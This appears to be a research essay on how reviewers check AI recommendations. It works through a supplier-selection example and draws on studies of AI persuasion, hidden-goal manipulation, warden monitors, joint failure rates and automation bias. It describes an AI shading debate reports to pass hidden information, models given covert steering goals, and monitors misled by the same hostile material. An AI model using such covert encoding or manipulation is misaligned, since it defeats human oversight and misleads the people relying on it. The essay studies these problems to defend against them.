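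They analyse this in a form of debate where two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. One AI reports a series of probabilities, and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The AI can shade its reports within that tolerance to convey information about a matter the judge never asked about, without hurting its chances of winning. The amount in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose looking for discrepancies that persist across rounds instead of testing each report separately. A manager could similarly check whether the assistant's omissions all favour the same firm.

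This result concerns idealised machines, and it measures the information in a transcript, not what a person comes to believe. Holland and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hu and colleagues as showing that language models can manipulate beliefs through their use of evidence, without making directly false claims.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

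Of eight strategies, providing a lot of facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in moral terms did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points.

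The extra claims were less reliable. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. But people don't seem to have been persuaded because of the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

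The more claims an AI makes, the harder its answer is to review. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. A reviewer who checked three at random would find no errors about a third of the time. The average condition had only 5.6 claims per conversation, few enough to check them all. Limiting the number of claims in a recommendation may therefore help a reviewer more than asking for further support, especially with models trained to win approval.

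Overtly manipulative language is a poor guide to an AI's influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. It was instructed either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, or to avoid deceiving people or inventing information.

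In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such tactics in the first version and 8.8% in the second. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and both did so more often than the cards. A filter that looks for guilt and fear would therefore still miss much of what changes people's minds. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not at reversing them or at getting people to stake a bonus on their choice. On health, it reversed more beliefs than either the cards or the other version. Results also varied by country, particularly between India and the other two.

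### Would a reviewer be as easy to persuade?

Skill at arguing gives people no obvious advantage over these systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. But those debaters were competing to persuade other people, whereas a reviewer has to avoid being persuaded of something false.

Reviewers will probably do better than the participants in these studies. Many political questions have no correct answer, and the participants had no duty to find errors. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs a fixed fee. A reviewer has a reason to be critical, often knows the subject and can ask for the original documents. Reviewers also tend to read a written answer, which is less persuasive than a conversation. In the political experiments, a 200-word message moved opinions by roughly 7 points, and a conversation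 with the same model moved them by 10 or more. A manager who questions the assistant about its recommendation is therefore using the more persuasive format.

Other differences make the reviewer easier to mislead. A participant in a political discussion can recognise that they are hearing one side of an argument, while a recommendation looks like the result of an impartial comparison. The participant also discusses one issue for about nine minutes, whereas a reviewer may have to check dozens of recommendations in a day.

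In the most relevant experiment, from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding agent could access, picked a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three funds. Each decision had better and worse answers, and people were given the information needed to tell them apart. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund with a high broker fee.

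Without further help, people made the choice the AI wanted 65.4% of the time. Some of them would have done so anyway, since even a guess between two candidates picks the weaker one half the time. Still, the participants had both candidates' profiles in front of them, so access to the evidence was not enough to protect them. They were not professionals, and none of these studies measured how many errors a trained reviewer would catch. My reading

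 is that the direction of these effects probably carries over to reviewers, while their size is unknown.

### A second AI that warns the reviewer

Wachowiak and colleagues designed the experiment to test a defence. For half of the participants, a second AI, called a warden, read the conversation as it happened and sent the person private warnings when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block anything or see the first AI's private reasoning. With a warden, people made the choice the first AI was steering them toward 30.4% of the time, less than half the rate without one.

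The warden helped most with investments, where it cut the AI's success by 45 percentage points. The reduction was 39 points for file access, which is the closest of the four to an approval decision, and 38 for the business strategy. In hiring it was only 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

The warden's main drawback was false alarms. When the first AI had no hidden goal, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the appropriate decision. In hiring, it too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. With file access, false alarms did less harm than it appears, because people who refused access to a whole folder usually offered to upload the particular files instead.

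The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched. In a larger set of simulations, where language models also played the people, the manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. Instructing the simulated person to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any warden look for manipulation, even a weak one.

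The supplier case is harder because the assistant has no hidden goal. It has accepted a false claim and is reporting it faithfully. A warden that read only the conversation would see a helpful assistant answering questions about four transport firms and would have little reason to interrupt.

If the warden also read the brochures and the draft contract, it could point out that the recommendation omits the complaint and the automatic renewal. But it would also find the audit on page 12 and conclude that the assistant had reported it correctly. Any hidden instruction that redirected the assistant could redirect the warden too, particularly if both ran on the same model. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test a warden that had read the same misleading material as the AI it was watching.

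In that situation the warden might do harm by staying silent. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and a manager who trusted it that much could take the absence of a warning as a second opinion in Supplier B's favour. The warden would be more useful if it could consult something Supplier B didn't write, such as the auditor's own list of clients. If it couldn't, it could mark each claim that rests only on the supplier's word, which would at least restore the doubt that the assistant's summary removed.

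## Measure whether the AI and the reviewer fail together

A second check is useful only when it catches errors the first one missed, whether it is a monitor watching the assistant or the manager who approves the contract. We can measure this by counting how often both checks fail on the same item.

### The formula for joint failure

Take a set of items that could mislead the assistant, such as brochures containing false or slanted claims. For an item x, let a(x) be the chance that it misleads the AI and h(x) the chance that the reviewer misses the problem. If the two judge the item separately, without seeing each other's answers, the chance that both fail on it is a(x) × h(x). The joint failure rate is the average of this product over all the items. Writing E for an average, it equals

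E[a] × E[h] + Cov(a, h)

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second, the covariance, measures whether items that are unusually hard for the AI are also unusually hard for the reviewer. It is positive if they tend to fail on the same items, negative if the reviewer tends to do better on items where the AI does worse, and zero if there is neither pattern.

The covariance between the assistant's and the manager's failures can matter more than their average failure rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of brochures are easy and independently mislead the assistant and the manager 5% of the time each, while the other 10% are hard and independently mislead each 55% of the time. Each then fails on 10% of brochures overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that both fail on 1%. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%. The manager therefore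 misses one problem in ten overall, but about one in three of the problems that misled the assistant.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio to measure whether the AI and its checker fail together. It divides the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and in the example it is 3.25. In the worst case, the checker misses exactly what the AI missed. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), if two AI auditors each miss a share p of problems, the share they both miss rises from p² when their errors are independent to p when they miss the same problems, at which point the second auditor adds nothing.

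The formula comes from research on software reliability. Some critical systems run several separately written versions of a program and act on the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing the versions separately doesn't make them fail independently. If programmers in general find some inputs harder than others, their programs will tend to fail on the same inputs. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied it to two different ways of checking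 one program, a situation close to that of an AI and a reviewer. They point out that the covariance can be negative if each method is good at finding what the other misses.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same missile-defence problem, with instructions not to discuss it, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline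 cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, but it shows that people working separately can still make the same mistakes.

### Attackers, and answers that come first

The averages in the formula depend on which items arrive, and an attacker can choose the items. If Supplier B sends only hard brochures, the joint failure rate in the invented example rises from 3.25% to 0.55², or about 30%. The covariance within that batch is zero because all the brochures are equally hard. An AI and a reviewer can therefore look statistically independent and still often fail together on what an attacker sends. A test should report the ratio and also the joint failure rate on items like those an attacker would choose.

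The formula also assumes that the manager judges the brochure without seeing the AI's recommendation. Usually the manager has seen it, so h(x) should be the chance that the manager misses the problem after reading the misled AI's recommendation. If the recommendation makes the manager less likely to notice the problem, the AI and the manager will fail together more often, even on items that the manager would have judged well alone.

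*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models how often a reader misses cancers when using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In its illustration, the reader misses 14% of easy cases when the software marks the cancer correctly and 18% when it does not. For difficult cases, the figures are 40% and 90%. Although nine in ten cases are easy, cutting the software's failures on them by a factor of ten lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Improving an AI is more useful where its errors make the most difference to the reviewer.

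But a gap like the one between 40% and 90% doesn't prove that the software's failure influenced the reader. Strigini and colleagues warn that the same pattern appears if some cases in the group are harder for both the software and the reader. To distinguish shared difficulty from influence, researchers need to see how people judge the same items without the AI's answer.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, compared readers with and without a computer aid. They first gave 20 readers from British breast-screening centres 60 cases with the aid's marks, deliberately including many cancers that the aid had missed. When the aid had placed no marks on a cancer case, readers correctly recalled the patient only 21% of the time. This result was unexpected, so the researchers gave the same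 mammograms to 19 other readers without the aid, who correctly recalled the patient 46% of the time. The cases were hard even for unaided readers, but the absence of marks apparently made readers more likely to miss the cancers.

Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. After the researchers excluded them, the detection rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the aid and 54% without it. However, Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the aid also did somewhat worse on cancers the aid had marked correctly (81% against 90%, not a statistically significant difference). Differences between the readers may therefore explain some of the gap.

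### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on approving commands gives enough detail to calculate how often the AI and the reviewer fail together. People caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same commands.

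The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic reports that 800 were blocked only by the check and six only by the person. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the check judged each command separately, so the simple formula applies. People missed 86.4% of the commands and the check missed 11.0%. If their failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have gotten past both, but 110 did. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Adding a person to the check would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

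Most of those 110 misses happened because people approved nearly everything, not because of the overlap. If the AI and the reviewers had failed independently, there would still have been about 100. When reviewers catch so little, the priority is to get them to notice dangerous commands at all. The overlap would matter more with reviewers who catch most problems. It's also unclear how general the overlap is, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. A few commands that were hard for both the AI and the reviewers, repeated across many testers, could explain the overlap.

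These figures assume that either the person or the check can stop a command. If the check referred suspicious commands to the person for a final decision, only the 137 that both blocked would be stopped, unless the referral made people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. In this study, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. One group of 44 saw only the actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven of these. They were no stricter than a group of 34 who were asked to approve every action, approving the seven 46.1% of the time compared with 40.3%. Not all seven were dangerous, though, and some people may have welcomed a call to the airport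 to confirm a flight.

### What people do with permission requests

The check's catch rate stayed flat over a session, whereas people's fell from about 17% to about 5%. An average catch rate can therefore hide poor performance late in a session. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may engage more with a plan because it is a single decision about work they care about. However, users often reject a plan just because they don't like it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses permission requests altogether.

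Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database was a 7. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which are a small and unusual part of all use.

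Anthropic was testing its own product. The software developer Simon Willison found the overall result convincing but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about security. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Auto mode may also do worse on other actions. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Anthropic had reported that auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

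The main limitation for studying inherited manipulation is that the dangerous commands had not deceived an AI. The vendor inserted them, and the testers read neither a hostile document nor an AI's argument for running them. The table is evidence that some commands are hard for both people and the check to judge, but it can't show whether an AI's mistake makes a person more likely to make the same one.

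Willison gives an example of the harder cases that are missing. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the downloaded program steals the user's data. The agent has a reason to run the command, and a person who checks the instructions will see that they call for it. Such a case could have a high a(x) and a high h(x), unlike a command chosen to be clearly dangerous.

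### Test the source and the answer separately

A better test for inherited manipulation would give each reviewer either the hostile source or a clean version, along with either a misled AI answer or a sound one, covering all four combinations. In the supplier case, the hostile brochure contains the invented audit and the clean one omits it. The misled answer recommends Supplier B because of the audit, and the sound answer recommends Supplier A, the better firm. Running the assistant on both brochures should produce suitable answers of each kind.

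The researchers would assign reviewers at random and record how many approve Supplier B. A reviewer can take part in all four conditions with different purchases, but shouldn't see two versions of the same one. Because every purchase appears in all four conditions, differences between them can't arise from some purchases being harder. Suppose the test gave these results, which are invented:

| Share approving Supplier B | Sound answer | Misled answer |
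|---|---|---|
| Clean brochure | 5% | 25% |
| Hostile brochure | 15% | 60% |

The hostile brochure alone adds 10 percentage points to the error rate, and the misled answer alone adds 20. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 35%. The actual rate is 60%, which is 25 points higher, presumably because the brochure and the answer seem to confirm each other. In that case, telling reviewers to check the brochure would do little to protect them. If the error rate with the misled answer were instead 25% whichever brochure people saw, the answer would be causing the extra errors.

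Reviewers who see the clean brochure can notice that the audit is missing, so the 25% may understate the risk to a manager who reads only the recommendation. Testing another group without the brochure would measure that risk.

The extra 25 points are the most informative result and the hardest to measure precisely. With 200 independent judgements in each condition, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way. With 50, it would be about 22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

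If the assistant falls for 20% of hostile brochures, the joint failure rate is 0.2 × 60%, or 12%. In the 80% of cases where the assistant resists the brochure, the manager reads it and approves Supplier B anyway 15% of the time. That adds another 12% and brings the overall risk of a bad contract to 24%. Half of the bad contracts would therefore go out after the assistant had given the right advice. A test with only clean brochures and sound answers would have put the manager's error rate at just 5%.

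### Plant known bad cases in normal work

An experiment covers only one period, but reviewers get tired and models change. A seeded test places a known bad case in a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. An organisation can run these tests continually, provided that approving a seeded case has no real effect, as in Anthropic's experiment.

At least some of the seeded cases should be ones that misled the AI, shown with the answer it gave. Errors invented by a colleague measure general alertness, which can be good even when the AI and the reviewer often fail together. Using both kinds allows a comparison like Ghanem's. If a manager misses 30 of 100 errors that the assistant made and 10 of 100 that a colleague planted, the ratio of the miss rates is 3. The two sets should otherwise be similar, for example in how serious the errors are.

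Seeded cases should also be rare and spread over the whole working day. People may look harder for problems when problems are common. Strigini and colleagues raise this concern about mammography trials, where cancer is much more common than in real screening, which finds it in fewer than 1% of patients. This effect may partly explain why people who reviewed every action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, while the testers in Anthropic's study caught few dangerous commands. In Yan's study, seven in 18 actions were unwanted, and the session was too short for much fatigue. Tracking how often reviewers reject good work is also necessary, because someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded case.

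A reviewer who catches every seeded case may still miss others. If the reviewer's true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero misses in n cases therefore gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the miss rate. A manager who catches all of 30 seeded cases could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases, and lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. At one case a week, that would take almost six years, so small organisations may need to pool results from several reviewers. But a pooled result is an average, so it can hide one reviewer who misses much more than the others.

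The bound applies only to cases like the seeded ones. Thirty brochures with the same invented audit test only one trick, and a manager who has learned to spot it may still miss a selective delivery record. Ghanem advises keeping the test cases confidential and changing them regularly, because an attacker who learns them can design a manipulation they don't cover. Ghanem also advises measuring again after every change of model.

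## Decide what the reviewer sees, and when

If seeded tests show that a reviewer misses too much, the organisation can change when the reviewer sees the AI's answer and how much of it they see. Both choices matter most for reviewers who could have judged correctly alone, because bad advice can lead them to a wrong judgement.

### How far a wrong answer pulls people

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes more thought. About a third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

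People never opened the chatbot for a little under half of the puzzles included in these averages. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure exaggerates its influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points out of 100, although roughly half of its answers were wrong.

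In the best-known study of experts, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though the drop was smallest among the most experienced. This drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones, and the study can't separate the two because it had no group grading without suggestions.

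A newer mammography study does include readings done without AI. Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham found that the typical reader caught 71% of cancers without AI but only 39% when the AI had missed them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly. A missing warning therefore seems to affect where people look as well as what they conclude.

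Written advice from a language model can mislead physicians too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. Because only half of the group's recommendations were wrong, the gap on those cases was presumably about twice the average gap. It was probably larger for physicians who read the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

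| Who judged what | Without AI | With correct AI | With wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Not tested | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, same study | Not tested | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, same study | Not tested | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Mammogram readers, share of cancers caught (AuntMinnie) | 71% | Not reported | 39% |
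| Physicians, written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | Not tested | 84.9% | 73.3% (half of the advice wrong) |

The rows use different tasks and scores, so the drops aren't comparable. Removing the AI wouldn't necessarily help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial in Pakistan, physicians with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they also ignored or misused some good advice.

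People do not always defer to the AI, however. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Each group supplied only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to the AI's errors. A false alarm may also be easier for an expert to reject than a missed cancer, because the expert can inspect the spot the AI flagged.

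Motivation and feedback also help. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people a small bonus for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Reviewers rarely learn so quickly whether they were right, but an organisation can tell them straight after each seeded case.

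### Judge first, then look

Cognitive forcing means making people form their own judgement before or while they see the AI's. For example, the purchasing manager could rank the four transport firms before opening the assistant's recommendation. The manager would have to read the price lists and references to do this, and could then adjust the ranking after reading the recommendation. If anchoring is the main problem, judging first should work well, because the first answer the manager considers is their own.

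Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people in *To trust or to think*. It reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

Judging first did not help the 48 physicians (18 of them final-year medical students) in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but set its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

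Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The others listened and answered before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who answered first ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of the physicians who answered first did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but they changed correct answers to match the AI's wrong ones.

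Anchoring cannot easily explain this, because it should have pulled these physicians towards their own first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although their accuracy did not fall. Repeated contradiction from a system with a stated accuracy of 96% may have worked like false feedback. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first may have performed better because the AI never contradicted an answer they had just given.

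The AI's answers also differed between the two experiments. The physicians saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal", whereas people in the 2021 experiment could compare the AI's explanation with their own thinking. The physicians also had no outside source to consult and could only replay the recording. Judging first may be more useful when people have some way to settle a disagreement with the AI.

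It is uncertain whether judging first did harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true difference in the last block anywhere from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The pattern over all four blocks, however, differed significantly between the groups. The study is good evidence that judging first brought no large benefit when the AI was failing badly, and weaker evidence that it made physicians perform worse.

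Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice such a decline because they can track results over many patients.

Their results also show why a review should be at least as accurate as the same people working unaided, not only more accurate than the AI alone. In the last block, the physicians did better than an AI that got everything wrong, but worse than they would have done without it.

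Reviewers who stick to a correct judgement may still act on the AI's wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when radiology residents graded a breast image correctly but received a wrong estimate from an AI, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The manager should therefore write down which contract to sign as well as how good each firm looks.

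Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer leaves a useful record, even where it doesn't improve the final decision. The organisation can count how often reviewers drop a correct answer after seeing the AI's and how often they correct a wrong one. It can also require an outside check whenever a reviewer switches to the AI's answer.

### Keep the two judgements separate

Under a stricter arrangement, the reviewer never sees the AI's answer. The manager and the assistant each choose a firm, and a colleague investigates if they disagree. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar option, in which AI replaces one of the two radiologists who examine each mammogram and reads it independently. Alternatively, the AI could sort cases by risk beforehand or advise the radiologist during the reading.

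The manager can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. The colleague could still defer to the assistant, so it makes sense to hide the source of each answer. This arrangement takes more work because the manager has to do the whole comparison without any help the assistant could have offered.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used a rule instead of a third person. The study took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI with web search judged whether each sentence was accurate, and so did people recruited online. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer.

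The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people. Using the people's answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave about 30 more correct answers than the AI alone and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

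This rule works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong, but a deceived AI may be very sure. If the assistant reads about Supplier B's audit 50 times, it will probably believe the claim every time, and the rule will never send it to the manager. Comparing separate answers also fails if the brochure deceives both the assistant and the manager, because the colleague then sees no disagreement.

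### Show the verdict, the reasons or only the evidence

Jain and colleagues then studied what to show people who get help from the AI. Their AI produced search results, selected quotations from web pages, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. One group judged sentences without help, and nine other groups each saw a different combination of this material. The groups averaged about 72 people. All the results below concern the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure.

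"Worse" in the last column of the table means overreliance. On the sentences the AI got wrong, people with help made significantly more mistakes than people without help.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
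| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people the AI's reasons and verdict together helped them most when the AI was right but misled them most when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Only the display with search results and quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It gave people the relevant material the AI had found without telling them what to conclude. The two opposing arguments caused no overreliance, though this may be because people ignored them. They were twice as long as any other display, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

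The difference between showing a verdict alone and showing it with a confidence score may mean little, since the drop with the score only just reached statistical significance. Still, adding the score didn't protect people, and neither did warnings in several places that the summary and evidence could be misleading.

When Jain and colleagues combined the quotations with their rule for dividing the work, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Part of this gain probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the average person's unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. An organisation should therefore repeat its tests as reviewers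 gain experience, because a display that helps them at first may later stop helping.

A confidence rating may be more useful if it doesn't come from the AI that gave the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

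Because the researchers had inserted those errors into ChatGPT's advice, another model with sound medical knowledge could notice them. As with the warden, extra models would help less if they had all read Supplier B's brochure.

### Get a source the AI did not choose

Showing the reviewer only the evidence works when the AI has found good material but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, but note that its quotations may still have been sound. A reviewer who reads a sound quotation without the AI's mistaken reasoning can reach the right answer.

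In the supplier case, by contrast, the assistant reasons well from false evidence, so removing its verdict and reasoning still leaves the manager with the brochure's claim about the audit. In the DeepMind study, the display guaranteed that each quotation really came from the web page. The same guarantee would protect the manager from quotations the assistant invented, but the display could still show the claim about the supplier's invented audit, because that claim really is in the brochure.

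The assistant also decides which quotations the manager sees, and a selective set of quotations without commentary would look more neutral than an argument for Supplier B.

Before looking at the assistant's evidence, the manager could write down which fact would most change the decision and who could confirm it. This would help the manager find a source that neither the assistant nor Supplier B chose. To confirm the delivery record, for example, the manager might call the auditor at a telephone number found independently. A customer from Supplier B's list of references would be a weaker check, because Supplier B picked the names. A web search helps only if it leads to something other than Supplier B's marketing.

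Nobody can check all 200 pages against an outside source, but a reviewer can realistically check the one or two claims that would change the ranking if they were false. None of the experiments above showed the same false evidence to both the AI and the person, so the case for an outside source rests on reasoning rather than a measured result. The four-way test of hostile and clean brochures with misled and sound answers could measure whether such checks help, if the researchers added a group of reviewers who had to consult an outside source.

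### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this oversight is meant to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of it. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but an assistant that compares transport firms would probably not count.

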